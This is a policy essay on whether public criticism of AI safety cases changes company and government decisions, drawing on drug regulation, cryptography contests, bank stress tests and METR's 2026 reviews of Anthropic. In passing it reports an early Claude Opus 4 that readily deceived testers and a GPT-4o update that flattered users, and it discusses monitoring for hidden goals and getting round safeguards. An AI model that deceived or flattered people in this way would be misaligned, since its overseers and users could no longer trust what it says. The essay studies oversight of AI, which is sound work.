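Experts kept disagreeing after they had the data. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, that found a benefit from oseltamivir (Tamiflu) only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. The Cochrane team had counted everyone who took the drug for flu-like symptoms. They distrusted the laboratory-confirmed group because patients on Tamiflu were 8% less likely to show the rise in antibodies that helps to identify an infection, so the drug might affect who counted as infected. Both sides could defend their choice, and no quick experiment could settle the disagreement.

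The effect on decisions was mixed. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu from the core of its essential medicines list to a lower tier, but US health officials kept recommending it for patients at high risk. The clearest change was in access to data. In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing trial reports for new medicines without waiting for a request.

Openness on this scale takes staff, and it can lapse. In *Open data 5 years on*, Doshi and Jefferson (2016) tracked 12 of their own requests to the EMA. The agency refused four at first, then granted three of those after appeals. The nine completed requests took a median of 43 weeks, and all but one of the releases contained redactions. Most of the pages the agency released went to other drug companies. EMA slides show that the agency began publishing reports proactively in October 2016, suspended the work in December 2018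 because of Brexit, and built up a backlog of more than 1,800 cases. According to the EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency resumed publishing for medicines with new active ingredients that its experts assessed from September 2023 onward.

### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential and let companies describe them as they liked. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases that followed and found that the companies had mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14% (Life Science Leader, *An Incomplete Response*). Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to consider an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues,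 2021) found that applicants had made public 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 rejection letters under the slogan "radical transparency". Most were already on its website because the drugs had later won approval (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). The 89 letters it added in September were a bigger step because they included the first public letters for drugs that were still waiting for approval or had never received it (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*). The agency promised to release new letters promptly from then on.

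The FDA kept publishing rejection letters for about seven months, then stopped in April 2026 after a law firm representing an unnamed drug company petitioned for more say over redactions. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the agency posted another batch in July, days after confirming the pause, and had proposed a rule to give the policy a stronger legal basis. The agency was still promoting the policy in October, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reports that it seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again by November.

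Nobody has yet measured whether the letters help anyone make better decisions. They do show how poorly a company's summary can represent a reviewer's objections, which is a reason to let AI evaluators publish in their own words. The stop-start history of their release also suggests that any promise to publish needs a budget for redaction. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered releasing the letters but decided against it, later saying that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them, not industry's objections.

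### Open and secret ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker will learn how the cipher works, and design it so that only the key has to stay secret. They also have an unusually clear way to check whether someone has broken a cipher, which is to ask that person to read a scrambled message.

In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited anyone to propose a new standard cipher. Fifteen designs qualified, and their designers had to publish every detail and explain their choices. The contestants then spent two years trying to break each other's designs. When Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, Magenta, at the first conference in 1998, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack before the conference ended. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, and renamed it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It now protects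 much of the world's internet traffic. After more than 25 years of public attacks, the best known attack on the full cipher with its shortest key is about four times faster than trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, which is still far too slow to be practical.

TETRA is a radio system used by police, armies and utilities in more than 100 countries. By contrast, its ciphers were kept secret from the 1990s by a European standards body, which showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed nondisclosure agreements. Three researchers at a small Dutch company, Midnight Blue, bought a TETRA radio online, broke into its software and extracted the ciphers. In 2023 they reported that one cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key but had a hidden step that cut it to 32 bits. That reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about 280 trillion, so an ordinary laptop could try all the remaining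 ones within minutes. The standards body later made the ciphers public.

TEA1's designers had weakened it deliberately to satisfy export controls, so this case doesn't show open reviewers finding a flaw that secret reviewers had missed. Secrecy hid the weakness from the utilities and foreign police forces that bought the radios, which damaged their decisions much as selective publication damaged doctors'. The researchers reported no comparable shortcut in TEA2, a secret cipher that the same body reserved for European emergency services.

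Experts working in secret have also been ahead of those working openly. In the 1970s IBM and the US National Security Agency strengthened an earlier encryption standard, DES, against a method of attack they kept secret. Academic cryptographers did not publish the method until about 1990. A closed group with enough talent and a strong motive can do excellent work. But outsiders could not tell that the changes to DES were improvements, and many suspected sabotage.

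### What the public missed

Public study can miss flaws even when the critics are skilled. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist attack even by quantum computers. Its underlying idea had been public since 2011, and it entered another NIST contest in 2017. NIST moved it into the fourth round in July 2022. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Belgium, recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem from an area of geometry that few cryptographers knew. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, acknowledged that someone could have spotted the attack at any time.

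Earlier the same year, another researcher had broken Rainbow, a finalist in the same contest, with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. So at least 2 of the 15 designs that reached the third round (13%) had a fatal flaw that years of public attacks had missed. Cryptography has better critics and quicker tests than AI safety, so the 1% chance of a serious flaw assumed in the earlier example of a safety case looks even more optimistic.

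The contest still worked, since both designs failed before governments and companies depended on them. The long schedule helped a great deal because it gave critics time to find the flaws. An AI company that publishes a safety case on the day it releases a model gives critics no time to do this beforehand.

Heartbleed was a much simpler mistake. OpenSSL, free software that secured a large share of the world's websites, let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. Each message included a stated length, and from March 2012 the software failed to check that it was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever was next in the server's memory, such as passwords. The mistake affected about half a million secure websites. Anyone could read the faulty code, but nobody reported the problem until spring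 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently within weeks of each other.

OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Thousands of companies relied on the code, and each could assume that somebody else had checked it. After the discovery, a group of technology companies pledged several million dollars to maintain OpenSSL and similar software. SIKE's critics had lacked the mathematics needed to break it, but almost any competent programmer who studied the right few lines of OpenSSL could have seen the problem. If a published safety case is long, readers could easily neglect it in the same way, especially its duller sections.

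### Published tests of banks

In early 2009, investors didn't know how much the 19 largest US banks would lose in the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators ran a stress test, which estimated each bank's losses if the recession deepened. On 7 May they published the results for each bank by name, although supervisors normally keep such findings confidential. The projected losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. Regulators told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion, and by November nine of them had done so without further government money.

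Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino measured how much each bank's share price moved around the announcement, beyond what market-wide movements would explain. Investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected. In a study of later tests, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that share prices and trading volumes moved unusually when results came out, particularly for riskier banks. Investors therefore learned something from the published results, even about companies they already had every reason to study.

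The effect of publication on the banks' safety is much harder to determine. The US Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that couldn't raise enough, and regulators could order them to raise it. Either measure might have calmed investors without published results. Europe published the results of its own test of 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test was weak, so publishing its results gave investors very little useful information.

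Publication can also weaken a good test. Suppose the published scenario includes a 30% fall in house prices but little about office buildings. A bank can improve its result by moving money from home loans to offices, whether or not offices are safer. If every bank does this, they all become vulnerable to a fall in office prices that the test doesn't cover. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra list this kind of behaviour among the drawbacks of disclosure.

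There is some evidence that banks can anticipate stress tests and temporarily adjust to them. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that a bank's projected losses had become highly predictable from the previous year's. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that banks facing the test raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter that the test would use, then reversed much of the increase.

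To limit gaming, the Federal Reserve tests each bank's position as it stood at the end of December and announces the scenario weeks later, when the bank can no longer rearrange its loans for that year's test. For years it also withheld important details of its models. Banks complained that they couldn't challenge errors in models they couldn't see, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models for comment. One of its governors, Michael Barr, objected that this would make the test easier to game.

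AI companies face a worse version of the same problem, because a model can learn published test questions during training. They can publish results and methods without publishing every question in advance. They could also release the full set of questions after they stop using it, so outsiders could judge whether it was a good test.

### Which of these conditions AI safety cases meet

Scrutiny worked best when skilled people had a reason to look, could check the evidence themselves, and could easily prove that they were right.

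| Case | Reason to look | What critics could check | What settled the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Rival designers wanted to win | The full design | A working attack |
| TETRA | One small team took an interest | Nothing, until the team extracted the ciphers | A working attack |
| Heartbleed | Very little money or credit for reviewers | All the code | A demonstration |
| Antidepressants | Academic interest | The FDA's account of each trial | Comparing two accounts of the same trial |
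| Tamiflu | A doctor's complaint about Cochrane's own review | 107 trial reports, after years of requests | Nothing so far |
| Bank stress tests | Investors had money at stake | Estimated losses for each bank | Share prices within days, actual losses much later |

AI safety cases partly meet the first condition. Academics and rival companies have reasons to find faults, and many people enjoy getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Few people have a reason to spend a month on the section about staff access controls, but prizes could give them one. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break two small versions of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's attack broke both. An AI company could pay for any objection to its safety case that its own staff accepted as serious.

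Lack of access to data is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders usually can't rerun the experiments behind a safety case, and they may not know which experiments the company ran. A public register could help, as it did for drug trials. Before running its safety tests, a company would file a list of them and the scores that would worry it, with any dangerous details sealed. A reader could then see, for example, that the company had planned ten tests and reported five, without learning how it builds its models.

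Only some claims are easy to test. If a company says that its model can't take over a water plant, a critic can refute this by getting the model to take over a replica. If it says that its safeguards hold, a critic can show a gap by getting around them once. Officials don't need to trust the critics of such claims, and can ignore any who have nothing to demonstrate. This greatly helps an official who faces forty conflicting critiques and can't judge between them.

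Failing to break a claim proves much less. Suppose a company says fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts get past its safeguards. Outsiders would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident of that, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is about 0.05. If the company claimed a rate below 1 in 10 million, they would need about 30 million attempts. The attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, who will try things the testers never thought of.

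Some of the most important claims are hard to confirm or refute. A company might argue that its model has no hidden goals, or that its monitoring would catch a model that did, and good behaviour in tests can't settle either claim. Critics of such claims are in the same position as the Cochrane team with Tamiflu. They can show that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but the company's experts can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

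## Whether criticism changes what companies and governments decide

A correct criticism of a safety case is useful only if someone with power over the model hears it in time and has a reason to act on it. Most outside reviews of AI companies have come too late. The table compares the dates of Anthropic's 2026 reports with the dates of METR's reviews of them.

| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Gap | Anthropic's models at the time of the review |
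|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, 10 February | 12 March | 30 days | Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about five weeks. |
| Automated research, late February | 8 May | About ten weeks | Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. |
| Misalignment, 14 August | 20 October | 67 days | Mythos 5.1 was already out. |
| Automated research, 14 August | 5 November | 83 days | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out four days later. |

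The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it was published. The criticism that the public read in November was about a situation nearly four months in the past. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August report also revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic meant to use this model only internally, so outsiders would have had no public release to prompt questions about it.

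The company hears criticism before the public does. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements with the February report on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. Anthropic knew what was wrong with its employee survey before it announced Mythos Preview in April, and more than six weeks before the public could read about it. Whether this affected any decision about Mythos Preview isn't public.

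Reviewers can also work before a release, but they have much less time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR's November assessment was far deeper and took 11 weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after METR published its summary on Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a deep review that starts when one model is finished will still be under way when the next one comes out. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of this delay because they would already know the company's systems.

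### What the companies changed

Most of the known changes are to documents. METR wrote two versions of its May review, one of the February report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected, which were to fix its summary of the employee survey and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools that employees had to imagine. These corrections would settle two objections, but not the more serious one, that the survey's answer options were too coarse.

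METR also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording, and measures that would give earlier warning of faster research. The August report discussed leading indicators of acceleration, which looks like a response. But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, and it had since clarified its threshold for automated research, so it had other reasons to rely less on the survey.

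Anthropic's February policy could have meant either that AI had doubled the rate of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Ordinary readers pointed out the ambiguity, which prompted Anthropic to specify on 2 April that it meant the rate of progress.

The two readings of the threshold differ greatly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double its old rate, partly because computing power also limits progress and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. Still, public criticism made the threshold clearer by ruling out the reading under which the company would have reached it much sooner.

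Anthropic has changed its review process too. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR wrote in its May review that it wanted to end Anthropic's right to veto publication. Anthropic no longer has that right under the terms announced in October.

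No frontier company has publicly said that a published review of its safety case or risk report led it to delay, cancel or retrain a model. The nearest example comes from private testing. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even internally, because it readily deceived people. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's warning may have helped, but the model was still in development and Anthropic might have fixed the problem anyway.

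Public complaints can lead a company to reverse a release even when critics have no safety case to examine. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users posted examples of the model flattering them absurdly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have caught the problem if they could have examined OpenAI's testing. The users had a much easier job than someone reviewing a safety case about hidden goals, because anyone could see the fault in a screenshot. OpenAI could also fix the problem by restoring the previous version.

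Competition gives a company a reason not to act on a criticism it accepts. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't commit to following its own recommendations for industry-wide safety if other developers don't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will host embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A reviewer who shows that a model falls short of the industry-wide recommendations may therefore persuade Anthropic without changing what it does.

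### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing could make it look as if outside reviewers changed the company's mind.

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. In that case, AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement from better algorithms and more computing power combined, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

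*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

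The company cited as its reason its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said the new model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, because a company can expect a model it hasn't finished to meet the threshold.

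The sequence doesn't show whether METR caused the change. Anthropic had written "may imminently meet" in a filing three days before METR published, but it could easily have learned of the findings before 2 November. METR's team had been working with the company's data since August, and Anthropic had to see the text before publication to make its redactions.

Anthropic had other reasons to revise the paragraph. It was about to sell shares to the public, and US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. Its forecasts may also have changed as it prepared Mythos 5.2. Dated drafts and internal forecasts might show which of these mattered, but outsiders don't have them. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

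On 6 November Cotra reached the same conclusion by comparing two public documents, METR's report and Anthropic's policy. She argued that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. Anyone who had read the two documents could have made the same argument, though the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration was redacted.

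It is also unclear what the statement changed in practice. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all of its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from its own models. It plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and get outside review of its progress. The policy doesn't require it to stop training or withdraw a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before, and said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

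### What governments and the public are allowed to see

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a system card for each model, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. It did not propose letting officials block a model. Later American state laws largely follow this approach, while European officials have stronger powers.

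| Rule | What the public sees | What officials see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | A full safety report on each covered model | No approval before release, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The company's framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | None |
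| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company's safety framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | None |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Very little | Models, up to 30 days before release | None under the order, but officials have used export controls |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Critics also have a formal way to reach the Commission, through a panel of independent scientists that can alert it to a model that seems to pose a serious risk. The Commission can then investigate but doesn't have to.

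According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. SB 53 fixes this problem by requiring large developers to publish their reports by the time they release a new frontier model. But a report published on the day of release still comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about internal use, which the public can't obtain under the state's records law. The office can't stop a company from using a model, even if an official there notices a fatal flaw. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about its compliance. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so for companies with those duties, such a fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

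New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The federal government has had the clearest effect on releases but has explained its decisions the least. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions the withdrawal as part of the models' "checkered history". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government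 now has a licensing system in practice.

In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had a good safety argument for withdrawing the models, or whether criticism influenced the decision. The withdrawal shows that a government can act within days when it wants to, but not that it acted on better advice.

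Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have the power to block a model but no fixed standard to judge it by.
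- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act would do the most to make criticism arrive in time to affect a release, because a company would need the regulator's approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could also examine models that companies use only internally. But to check the regulator's reasoning, the public would also need access to the safety case, the evaluators' objections and the regulator's reply, even if some details stayed secret. None of the bills is law, and each would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

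### When public experts vote against a drug

The FDA is an example of a regulator that hears expert criticism in public but is free to ignore it. For difficult decisions, it can convene a committee of outside experts, who read briefing documents, question the company and the agency's staff, and hold an advisory vote in an open meeting.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared advisers' votes with FDA decisions in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*. The FDA approved drugs after 97% of favourable votes and 33% of unfavourable ones.

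In an earlier study covering 2008 to 2015, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations, and was usually stricter than the committee when it did. Across the two studies, which covered different years and sets of decisions, the agency doesn't seem to lean consistently towards approval or refusal. Agreement between the agency and a committee isn't evidence that the committee influenced the decision, because the agency's staff read the same trial results and would often reach the same conclusion if the committee never met.

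The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's. The company had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. Its later analysis of more of the data suggested a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

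The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, based on evidence that it removes amyloid plaques from the brain, an effect the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument. Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the 2023 study of advisory votes.

The agency avoided the criticism by switching arguments, without rebutting it. An AI company could do the same. If reviewers reject its claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the company could argue instead that the model's safeguards will hold, and release it without outside review of that claim. A fair process would send the new argument to the reviewers too.

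The committee's criticism still affected other organizations' decisions. Several large hospitals refused to give patients the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Medicare might have limited coverage even without the committee's vote, but the public record of the objections made that decision much easier to defend.

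AI companies also depend on customers, insurers and investors, who could react to a published objection even if the company had rejected it. This pressure helps most with products that need buyers and much less with internal deployment, since a company can use a dangerous model for its own research without selling it to anyone.

### Who has the time and skill to review

A few organisations do much of the outside reviewing. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR's staff overlook a problem, several companies and governments may miss it too.

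Reviewing every major AI model would take few people, and companies and governments could afford them. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If six companies each released five major models a year, and every model needed a review that size, the total would be about 810 person-weeks, or 18 people working full time. Covering four kinds of risk in the same depth would take about 72 people.

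Suitable reviewers are hard to find because they have to understand frontier models well enough to question the companies' best researchers, pass security checks, and give up financial ties to the companies that would pay them most. Adding staff can't shorten every review, because some interviews and experiments can't begin until others have finished.

AI could take over part of the work. It can already check calculations, search transcripts and rerun tests much faster than people. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the misalignment section. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised one of the concerns he did, about how far the company's tests of its models' behaviour can be trusted. But Claude's review isn't independent, because the section is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

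AI is still poor at judging which research ideas are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have done only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%.

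Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it. That lower score could be bad luck, but the models showed no sign of improving on this test, even though they had improved greatly at coding and mathematics. People don't match the labels perfectly either, so part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what good research looks like.

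Suppose an official receives 40 criticisms of a safety case, 4 of them serious, and uses AI to decide which to read. If the AI judges each criticism correctly 60% of the time, which is a rough guess, it would pass on about 17, including 2 or 3 of the serious ones. At the human rate of 77%, the official would get about 11, including 3 of the serious ones. The AI would save the official more than half of the reading but discard one or two objections that might have changed the decision.

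AI also makes it easy to write criticisms that look convincing, so the official may soon receive 4,000 instead of 40. For now, AI reviewers will probably be most useful for raising objections they can demonstrate, for example by getting around a safeguard or finding a mistake in a calculation. The official can check these without relying on the AI's judgment.

### Rules that would link criticism to decisions

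Rules could make criticism harder for companies and regulators to ignore, even though they can't force anyone to agree with it. When American agencies write regulations, for example, they usually have to publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can overturn the regulation if they ignore an important objection. The Atomic Energy Commission had to defend its reactor-cooling rule in a similar but far more demanding process.

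A fixed comment period would give critics time to object before the decision. A company could publish a redacted safety case 30 days before a planned model release and accept objections for the first 20 days. This need not delay the release by another month, because the US framework already gives officials access to models up to 30 days in advance, and the two periods could overlap. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption. A month is too short for a review as deep as METR's, so embedded evaluators would have to start earlier.

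A public release couldn't be the only trigger for the comment period, because companies could then avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. A company, which may have good reasons not to announce an internal model, could show the safety case to its embedded evaluators and a regulator before wide internal use, and publish a redacted version later.

**A duty to answer** objections would stop a company from ignoring them without explanation. US law already imposes a similar duty in transport. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Secretary can still refuse, but the public can read the reasons and return to them after the next accident.

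An AI company couldn't answer thousands of comments carefully. An independent reviewer could select the serious objections, combine duplicates and publish a list, and the company would have to answer each one. Because the company might still reply with vague reassurance, the reviewer should be able to mark an objection as unresolved. The reviewer should also see any new argument the company adds. The FDA approved aducanumab on grounds that its advisory committee hadn't been asked to consider, and a company could otherwise do the same.

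**A named decision-maker** would sign the answers and take responsibility for the release. Anthropic's policy already names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the company decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. A similar rule could send unresolved objections to the board before a release. The board could still approve the model, but its members couldn't later claim that they were unaware of the objections.

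Following these rules would take time, and companies would want their rivals to follow them too. A government with the power to block models could require every company to follow them. The government should also follow them, because the public learns no more when a regulator secretly rejects its advisers' objections than when a company does.

It would help show whether outside criticism changes decisions if the decision-maker wrote down a provisional decision, any conditions, and an estimate of the risk before reading the outside review, then recorded the final versions afterwards. An auditor could hold the sealed records and publish a yearly count of how many decisions changed and how. A decision-maker might still exaggerate or hide the critics' influence, and the records would miss any improvements a review led to in the safety case before the provisional decision. But if Anthropic had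 kept such a record in the autumn of 2026, its auditor would know much more about whether METR's findings affected the statement of 10 November.
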